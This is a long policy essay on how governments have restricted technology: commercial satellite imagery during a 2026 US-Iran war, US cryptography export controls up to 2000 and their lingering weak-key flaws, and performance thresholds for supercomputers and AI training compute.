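On 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began, the Pentagon's mapping agency signed a contract with Space Imaging for exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's pictures of the country. The initial coverage cost a little over $1.9 million. Ikonos was the only commercial satellite in operation with one-metre resolution, so the contract prevented anyone else from buying commercial pictures of Afghanistan that detailed. A Space Imaging executive described the deal as "a wonderful business transaction". The campaign group Reporters Without Borders objected that it was "disguised censorship".

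The government could have issued a shutter-control order, but it had good reason not to. News organisations had argued since the 1990s that such an order would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Kruczek points out that a purchase gave them nothing to challenge, because Space Imaging was fulfilling a contract. He also thinks that licence conditions avoid the constitutional problem altogether, but this is less certain than he suggests, because no court has ever ruled on a shutter-control order.

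The deal ran out within months. Repeating it now would be too expensive, because Planet Labs, a Californian company, alone operates more than 200 satellites. But the government kept buying in another way, and its spending soon determined which companies survived. In 2003 and 2004 it awarded contracts worth about $500 million each to two of Space Imaging's competitors to help them build new satellites. Space Imaging got none, and one of the winners bought it. From 2010 the merged company, GeoEye, shared ten-year government contracts worth up to $7.3 billion with its rival DigitalGlobe. Two years later budget cuts removed much of GeoEye's share, and DigitalGlobe bought the company. After further changes of owner and name, DigitalGlobe is now Vantor, the best-known American seller of very sharp pictures.

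Planet increasingly depends on the same customer. It went public in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, which legally committed it to weighing society's interests as well as its shareholders'. Its original pitch was to photograph the whole Earth every day and make the pictures widely available. By early 2026 it was telling investors that defence and intelligence work was a main source of growth, and in February it set up an advisory board for that business.

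### The restrictions of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf by 96 hours. Later that month it lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to Iran and to allied bases. Planet had also delayed pictures during the war in Gaza, by 30 days. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the company made its March decision in discussions with experts inside and outside the government because it was concerned that an enemy could use the pictures against allied troops and civilians.

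The indefinite hold came on 4 April. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, a Reuters report (Shakil, 2026), described an email in which Planet told customers that the government had asked all providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region. Planet would withhold pictures dating back to 9 March, and expected to do so until the war ended. Customers could still apply for individual pictures, which Planet would release if the need was urgent or the public interest justified it. The area covered all of Iran, the Gulf states and other active conflict zones in the region, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*, which cited the New York Times's report of the same day.

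Planet did not name the agency that made the request, and the Pentagon refused to comment. The request seems to have had no legal authority behind it. According to the company's email, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, the government asked providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". The trade publication SatNews (2026) called it a directive and reported that pictures were subject to Pentagon review. Planet's own wording is better evidence of whether the request was voluntary, but the difference may have mattered little in practice. If the Pentagon did review pictures before release, customers faced something close to a formal restriction, without the limits on time and area that come with one.

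Planet complied with the government's request and wrote that it had gone to everyone, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Vantor already had its own restrictions, with much the same effect, on who could order new pictures, or buy old ones, of places where American and allied forces were operating. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes the company as saying that these decisions "are not mandated by any government, military organisation, or third party". A third American company, BlackSky, did not immediately answer Reuters. In July intelligence officials confirmed that they gave companies "guidance" on sensitive areas, according to *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. A company given such guidance could plausibly do what officials wanted without being asked.

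The same investigation found that some operators earned up to 59 percent of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies. It also found blank areas far from Iran, including Cyprus, Crete, Djibouti, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California.

By then Planet had begun restoring its Middle East pictures, as SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July. The same day, Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) described newly released pictures as among the clearest evidence yet of the damage to Iranian military sites. Releasing pictures of the enemy's losses first suits the government that asked for the blackout, but the reason may only be that pictures of ruined Iranian bases were the least sensitive in the archive.

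Restrictions continued into the autumn on a smaller scale. On 6 October the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp pictures had "shrunk significantly" as tensions eased. Apollo had a commercial interest in sounding encouraging, but it also had to know what it could deliver. In November *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*, a New York Times opinion video (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), described a blackout lasting much of the year. According to the summary in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), the video found restrictions across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed.

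Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still listed Gaza and southern Lebanon as affected on 30 November. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on 2 December that companies were limiting access to pictures of the Middle East. Both may rest on the Times's earlier work, so they are weak evidence of how many pictures were still being withheld by December.

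### Security and accountability

The case for withholding pictures is strongest when they are recent. Recent pictures show an attacker which aircraft are on the ground, where a ship has docked, and whether the last missile hit or another is needed. Administration officials and members of Congress feared that Iran would use commercial pictures to target American forces, and people had already died in strikes on bases in the Gulf.

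But a delay of a few days removes much of this danger, because an aircraft seen on a runway on Monday has probably left by Friday. Runways, barracks and fuel tanks do not move, and Iran could have found them in pictures taken before the war. Unlike a short delay, an indefinite hold conceals things that change slowly, such as a newly dug-in air defence battery or the progress of repairs. It also keeps both the enemy and the American public from seeing how badly a base has been damaged.

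Iran had other sources in any case. The strikes that the Times investigation linked to satellite pictures relied on foreign satellites, and SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) identified Russia as one of the suppliers. Kevin O'Connell, who ran the Commerce Department's space office during the 2020 rewrite, told the Times that China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

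The best evidence comes from the Washington Post, which in May documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) explains that the Post's reporters did this without American pictures. They identified the locations shown in 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media, and checked 109 of the images against free pictures from Sentinel-2, a European government satellite. American newspapers had to rely on Iranian images, and Iran plainly had plenty of sharp pictures of the bases it was attacking, although some of the published ones may date from before the April request.

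Journalists and researchers lost more. Early in the war, satellite pictures had revealed American strikes on civilian sites and more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted. CBS News used Planet's pictures to show that a strike near a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, had also destroyed buildings inside a neighbouring military compound, which helps the public judge what the attackers were aiming at. Sentinel-2 cannot replace such pictures, because its 10-metre pixels can confirm that a large building has gone but rarely what kind of building it was or what hit it. Ballinger, a lecturer who built a tool in 2023 to track destruction in Gaza, needs both sorts of picture for that reason. The losses extend beyond the war, since inspectors of Iran's nuclear programme and aid agencies planning for refugees use the same archives.

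The Defense Secretary answered that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". That answer is less persuasive because the government has not given a full account of its own.

America's allies in the Gulf also learned that Washington could cut off the pictures they relied on during a war on their own territory. A company in Abu Dhabi now has five fully operational radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, and in August Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which fly their own imaging satellites. Kelevitch doubts that any of this makes the Gulf states independent. The Abu Dhabi satellites come from a partnership with Iceye, a Finnish firm, and by mid-July the European Union's export-control system had already delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic request from Washington. The United States can therefore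 influence some foreign suppliers through their governments, but not Russian or Chinese ones, and each blackout gives customers another reason to look for a supplier outside American influence.

### Order, purchase or request

Every American operator still needs a licence. The licence's emergency power to restrict pictures has been less useful, because a cabinet secretary must request each order, others can read the limits it sets, and news organisations can challenge it in court. The power may not apply to much of what Planet sells, since the company's main fleet appears to fall into tier 1 under the 2020 rule. Those satellites take pictures at a resolution of 3 to 5 metres, which many foreign firms can match.

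Exclusive purchase worked once, when the market had one seller. Only the government's influence as a customer remains of that approach. Ballinger says pressure carries weight with these companies "because the American government is their biggest customer". Investors did not object to the blackout, as Planet's shares rose more than 16 percent in the days around the announcement.

The informal request is the control that survived, because government contracts gave the companies a reason to comply. It cost nothing, took effect within days and covered pictures that a formal order might not have reached. Congress may yet make it more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate imaging companies, starting with those that regularly supply the government.

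But the request did much worse at controlling who got the pictures. It changed what newspapers, aid agencies and allied governments could see, and probably made Iran's work somewhat slower or more expensive, but it did not stop Iran from obtaining sharp pictures of American bases. The 2001 purchase probably came closer to denying an enemy the pictures, because no other company could sell equivalent ones and no country with imaging satellites was supplying the Taliban.

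## Cryptography: export licences for software and ideas

From the 1970s until 2000, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. The licensing rules kept encryption weak in much of the software that ordinary people used, though determined users could still get strong encryption elsewhere. The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, but some websites still accepted the weakened versions fifteen years later.

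### The end of the NSA's near-monopoly

The NSA feared that outside research would lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers it could not break, or to change their own codes after learning from published papers that those codes were weak. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, reports that the agency intercepted and deciphered the Soviet side's negotiating positions during arms talks in 1972. New published theory could also shorten the working lives of American cipher machines. Some machines still in use in the early 1980s dated from soon after the Second World War, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

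In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the paper that introduced public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which governments often sent by courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how two people could agree on a key over an open line, even if someone was listening. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, devised a practical system called RSA. An RSA user multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires knowing the two primes. If the primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer.

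Businesses wanted encryption too. By the early 1980s American banks were moving some $400 billion a day by computer, according to Pierce. The government had already adopted a standard cipher for unclassified data, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, IBM had developed a cipher with a 128-bit key but offered the government one with a 56-bit key after discussions with the NSA. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher that would stop thieves but that the agency itself could break.

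### Reviewing papers before publication

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, giving only his home address. He warned that presenting cryptography papers at its next symposium could break arms-export law. The NSA's director later said Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them if the government prosecuted.

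The Patent Office also imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, and on a cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers planned to sell. After public protests, it withdrew both orders within months. In May 1978 the Justice Department concluded in an internal memo that using arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

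The NSA then tried persuasion. At its director's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 proposed a voluntary scheme. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would promptly return it with any changes it wanted and as much explanation as it could give. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. They could also ignore the result. Davida, a member of the group, voted against the scheme because he thought it could lead to a compulsory one.

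By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce still called the scheme a failure, quoting a description of it as "all but officially ignored". The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a sizeable share, but the scheme caused little friction mainly because it had little power to stop publication. The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough, but nobody had to submit one, and the biggest breakthroughs of the period were already in print.

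Wallerstein also pointed out that cryptography was an unusually easy field to review. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and an agency that understood their work.

### Munitions licences and the 40-bit limit

Software companies were easier to control than professors, because they had to sell their products openly. Encryption was on the United States Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. Courts could not review the decision to list an item, and the law did not require officials to consider whether foreign companies already sold equivalent products. From 1992 the department readily approved mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could sometimes get 56-bit DES.

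A key is a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker who doesn't have it can try every possible string. Each added bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2^128, so trying them all takes 2^88, or roughly 300 trillion trillion, times as much work.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, the key lengths in the export rules compare as follows.

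| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | When mass-market exports became broadly legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds | 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days | End of 1998 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.5 years | January 2000 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years | January 2000 |

In the early 1990s a 40-bit key could still stop a casual eavesdropper, but not an agency with the NSA's computers. That advantage was gone by January 1997, when Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university workstations.

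Lotus, a software company, found a way to give foreign customers more protection without making the NSA's work harder. From 1996, the export version of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to search for the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64.

This kind of bargain could not cover free software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon circulated abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The rules also allowed Phil Karn, an engineer, to export a book that contained encryption code but not a disk with the same code. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this difference between paper and disks to send a new version to Europe as printed books, which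 volunteers scanned and turned back into working software.

### The Clipper chip and key recovery

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a scheme to give the public strong encryption while ensuring that the government had a way to decrypt it. USACM (1994), the US policy committee of a computer scientists' association, quotes the official description of the scheme as "a voluntary program". The scheme relied on the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key, which the government split into two halves and stored at two agencies. During a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted under the chip's permanent key. Police with a wiretap order could collect both halves, recover the call's key from the block and listen.

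A 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from tampering with the block, but it had only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try fake blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police could not use the block to decrypt it.

Lack of demand did more damage than Blaze's attack. Because the scheme was voluntary, criminals could buy something else, and foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the American government held. AT&T sold few telephones with the chip, mostly to the government.

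The Clinton administration then tried a milder version called key recovery, in which a company or other third party would hold the spare key. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length, and 56-bit products without it if they promised to develop a recovery system within two years. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes a federal advisory committee's finding that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The administration stopped requiring the promise in 1998.

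### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint and have many uses besides secrecy, and Snuffle could turn a hash function into a cipher. Its human-readable source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a licence to publish the code, an academic paper about it, or even instructions in English. After he sued in 1995, the department exempted the paper.

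On 6 May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint on speech. A licensing system of this kind needs firm deadlines and prompt court review. Under the export rules, officials could refuse any licence they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the case to the President, and nobody could challenge a refusal in court.

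The government argued that it was regulating the code's function, not the ideas in it. The majority rejected the idea that "even one drop" of functionality could remove the code's protection as speech. The dissenting judge thought that most people use source code to protect their messages, not to share ideas, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

The ruling that code is speech did not stand, although people often cite the case as having settled the question. The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but he lost in 2003 for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment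 protects source code, but it accepted that national security might sometimes justify regulating such code.

The Ninth Circuit judges took no position on object code, the translated version that a computer runs, so the ruling would have done little to protect AI model weights even if it had stood.

### The 1999 count and the January 2000 rule

In June 1999 Hoffman and colleagues reported that 35 countries outside the United States were making 805 products with encryption, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers with longer keys than DES. Britain made the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Russia and Iran also made some.

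An industry group that opposed the controls partly funded the research, which counted products on offer rather than sales. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets, but that buyers could not judge a product's real strength and sometimes chose a foreign one because the American one looked weaker. The German company Brokat got into Internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. It soon had half the European market, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The export limits were therefore costing American companies sales of much more than encryption.

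Officials had no duty to respond to such evidence. When President Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department, he declared that exports could do harm even if foreign companies sold comparable products, and that the facts about those products' availability were too secret for a court to examine. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), from the Commerce office that issued the licences, still said that only a few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and that those countries generally shared American concerns. Its figures suggest that licensing rarely blocked a sale outright. In the 1999 fiscal year the bureau processed 1,749 applications and denied 20, though companies may not have applied when they expected a refusal.

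The White House announced a new policy on 16 September 1999, three months after Congress heard the results of the count. CSPRI, the institute behind the count, says on its page *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that the count "arguably" led to the change. It probably helped, but the administration was already under pressure from the Bernstein ruling and from a bill to loosen the controls, which had 258 co-sponsors in the House, well over half its members.

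The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000. It let companies export encryption of any strength to private buyers in almost every country after a technical review. They could sell retail products to foreign governments too. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they emailed the bureau a copy or a link, and they did not have to check who downloaded it. Seven countries remained off limits: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

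### What remains of the controls

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* described a policy with three parts: a review before sale, reports afterwards, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. All three parts are still recognisable. Companies can classify many ordinary products themselves, but for more sensitive ones, such as some network equipment, they must send the Commerce Department a classification request and wait 30 days. Depending on the product, they may then have to file reports once or twice a year. Some sales to foreign governments still need a licence. Sales to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and to people and firms on government blacklists, are largely prohibited. Since 2021 most programmers who publish open-source code with standard encryption have no longer had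 to notify the government by email.

These rules cover most commercial exports of encryption from the United States, but they do little to change who gets it, since someone in Tehran can download it free. They are probably most useful to the government as a source of information, because the reviews and reports show officials what companies are selling and how it works.

### Weak keys that outlived the rules

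To comply with the old export limits, engineers in the 1990s built a weak "export-grade" option into the standard for secure web connections. Many websites still supported it after 2000 because nobody had turned it off.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. An attacker on the same network could alter that exchange so that the website sent an export-grade RSA key, and many browsers wrongly accepted it. These 512-bit keys were weak because factoring an RSA number is far quicker than trying every possible key. The researchers could factor one in about seven hours with around $100 of rented computing. About a third of secure websites, including the NSA's, were vulnerable at first.

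Logjam, disclosed that May, used the same trick against Diffie and Hellman's method and affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. Many of these sites used the same large prime number, so an attacker could do the hardest part of the calculation once and then break individual connections in about a minute.

Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws that researchers revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a European radio standard that police forces use in many countries. One of its ciphers had an 80-bit key with an effective length of only 32 bits, which left an attacker with about 280 trillion times fewer keys to try.

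### Failure or bought time

The history of PGP and the 1999 count are the main evidence that export controls on copyable software fail. The lag was close to zero for anyone who wanted a strong cipher, because researchers in Switzerland had published IDEA, which has a 128-bit key, by 1991. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable and would do more good than harm, but it recommended relaxing the export controls gradually rather than abolishing them.

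Defenders of the controls can reply that most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. For these users, the lag lasted until 2000. Companies that did not want to maintain two versions of a product often sold the weak one to everyone, including Americans. An agency that collects foreign communications in bulk benefits from weak defaults even if its most careful targets encrypt everything. Some opponents agreed that the controls were effective. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption".

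The controls probably gave the NSA some extra years of easy interception, but it is hard to say how many. About half of web pages still loaded without encryption in early 2017, long after the limits had ended, so cost and habit must explain much of the delay in adopting it. What the agency learned in those years is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the lost sales and the flaws found in 2015.

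Hosted services may be easier to control than published code. Once PGP was abroad, the American government could not get it back. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a government can cut off access to a hosted AI model within days, as the June 2026 export order showed, but an open-weight model is more like PGP. A hosted service can still lose customers if a foreign company offers something as good without the restrictions, as American browsers lost German banks.

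## Supercomputers and AI training: controls set by a performance threshold

A fast computer is easier to stop at a border than an encryption program, because somebody has to build and ship it. From the early 1990s the United States required special export licences for computers above a set speed. As ordinary computers got faster, officials raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002. Lawmakers now use a similar threshold to decide which AI models to regulate, set by how much computation developers used to train them. This threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

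### From named machines to a speed limit

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s its members controlled nearly every computer sold to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study funded by the Commerce Department, found few Cold War cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a powerful Western computer. But by the mid-1980s factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and the department lifted its controls on the first of them in January 1985.

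Only the United States and Japan made the most powerful computers, which governments wanted for designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and hunting submarines. In 1984 the two countries agreed to control exports jointly, using a list of about ten named models. They had to revise the list whenever a company launched a faster machine, and because the terms were secret, manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a published speed threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

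An exporter worked out a machine's MTOPS from its hardware specifications, mainly the speed of its processors and the length of the numbers they handled. The exporter didn't have to run any software, so the figure was simple to calculate and hard to dispute. A buyer in a risky country might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance of the machine, checks on its activity records and limits on who could use it.

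Within two years some desktop workstations exceeded the limit. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because her company's workstations now counted as supercomputers.

In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, without a licence. In tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, the licence threshold was 10,000 MTOPS. In tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, it was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The government essentially banned sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

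A lower limit for military buyers works only if the seller knows who the buyer is. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how Russia got 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory after Washington had refused to license such sales. A Chinese military research institute bought a Sun Microsystems computer through a distributor in Hong Kong. In November 1997 Congress required companies to give notice of any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS, and officials to check on the machines after delivery. By January 2002 the inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits, some to computers no longer fast enough to need a licence.

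The same law required the President to justify each increase in the notice level to Congress and then wait six months, a period Congress later cut to 60 days. The threshold still rose 27-fold between July 1999 and January 2002.

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Buyers it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Most countries outside the US–Japan agreement |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
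| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

Officials based these thresholds mostly on what the industry was about to sell. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the threshold at 28,000, which the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) calls "a realistic and enforceable control level". They paid much less attention to what a buyer could do with such a machine. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the President's report to Congress covered 22 military uses, although a government-funded study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. By 2004 a new desktop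 computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

### A test for any threshold

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart worked out when a threshold of this kind makes sense. Some dangerous uses must really need fast computers, hostile countries must have the skill to pursue those uses, and governments must be able to control the machines. This gives a test:

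fastest uncontrollable machine ≤ threshold < slowest machine that can do the dangerous work

The threshold has to be high enough that officials don't spend their time licensing machines that anyone can buy elsewhere, but low enough to cover the machines that can do dangerous work. No threshold can meet both conditions if machines whose sale can't be controlled can already do that work.

To find the fastest computer that governments could not control, Goodman and colleagues looked at each model's size, the number sold, the number of dealers selling it, and whether a buyer could easily upgrade it. They assumed that governments lose control of a model about two years after its launch. They estimated the limit at about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995 and forecast 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. They then asked American military engineers for the minimum computer speed their work required. One group of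 uses, including acoustic sensor development, required at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting, required at least about 10,000.

In mid-1995, then, any threshold from 4,200 to just under 7,000 MTOPS would have passed the test. The threshold in force was 1,500. The 7,000 that replaced it for civilian buyers was about as high as the test allowed, while the 2,000 for military buyers was still too low. By 1997 uncontrollable machines had probably exceeded 7,000 as well, but officials didn't raise the threshold until 1999. In the meantime, the test might have allowed a threshold between 7,600 and 10,000, which would at least have protected the more demanding uses.

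Much of the computing power used for military work was already beyond control in 1995. Many of the roughly 600 military design and testing jobs in the study needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS Cray. The study also concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon.

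The upper limit is the weaker part of the test because it depends on what American engineers said they needed. Scientists with poor computers sometimes write better programs that need less computing power, and better algorithms also reduce the requirement. The uncontrollable level rises while the power needed for any particular job falls, so the policy lasts only if new and more demanding uses keep appearing. Goodman and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise at least once a year.

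Goodman and Wolcott repeated it in 1998, with Patrick Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They judged that the controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to name an extremely important use that a hostile country was likely to pursue and that export controls would seriously delay.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

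The controls applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could connect many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, with a fast network and split a problem among them. By May 1999, clusters built from off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold that the government set the following year. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had also built a cluster. A government laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

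Supercomputers remained useful after clusters became available. Scientists at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Some problems are also hard to divide among a cluster's machines, because each part constantly needs results from the others and the network is too slow. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues estimated that clusters could handle about two-thirds of the military research and design programmes they examined, at some level of adequacy.

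MTOPS could not show the difference because it left out memory and the speed of the links between processors. Advisers to the Commerce Department looked at three other performance measures and found that none would solve the problem of clusters.

In 2006 the government adopted a new measure of computer performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. The measure counts only calculations on the long, precise numbers used in scientific simulations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which are specialised to apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The threshold was 0.75, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion calculations per second, and any other machine above 2.5 trillion.

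Officials chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters were already on the public list of the world's fastest computers. In effect, they stopped trying to control ordinary hardware and kept control of the specialised machines that few companies made. This was sensible, but even the new threshold didn't last. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to raise it in 2009, and Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* reports another increase in 2015.

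In October 2022 the Commerce Department returned to controlling ordinary hardware, this time because of AI. It restricted the sale of chips for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined by the total speed of all the chips within a given volume, so a cluster counted as a supercomputer. It also set thresholds for individual AI chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections to other chips, which put it just under the limit. A year later the department rewrote the thresholds to cover the A800.

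### Counting the operations that train a model

MTOPS measured a machine's speed, whereas AI laws set their thresholds by the total number of arithmetic operations a developer has performed. A slower cluster can reach the same total by running for longer. At 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, and one a tenth as fast would take about four months.

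For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights in use × number of tokens

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and uses 37 billion weights for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the training run.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Developers of models above this threshold must report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a plan for managing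 catastrophic risks.

Belfield explains that regulators use the number of operations as a proxy for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, or even released it. A company can work out the number in advance, and a small company can easily tell that the law doesn't apply to it.

But a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable guide to capability each year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. At a threefold rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, barely above the European threshold. A year later it will take about 3.7 × 10^24, below both laws' thresholds.

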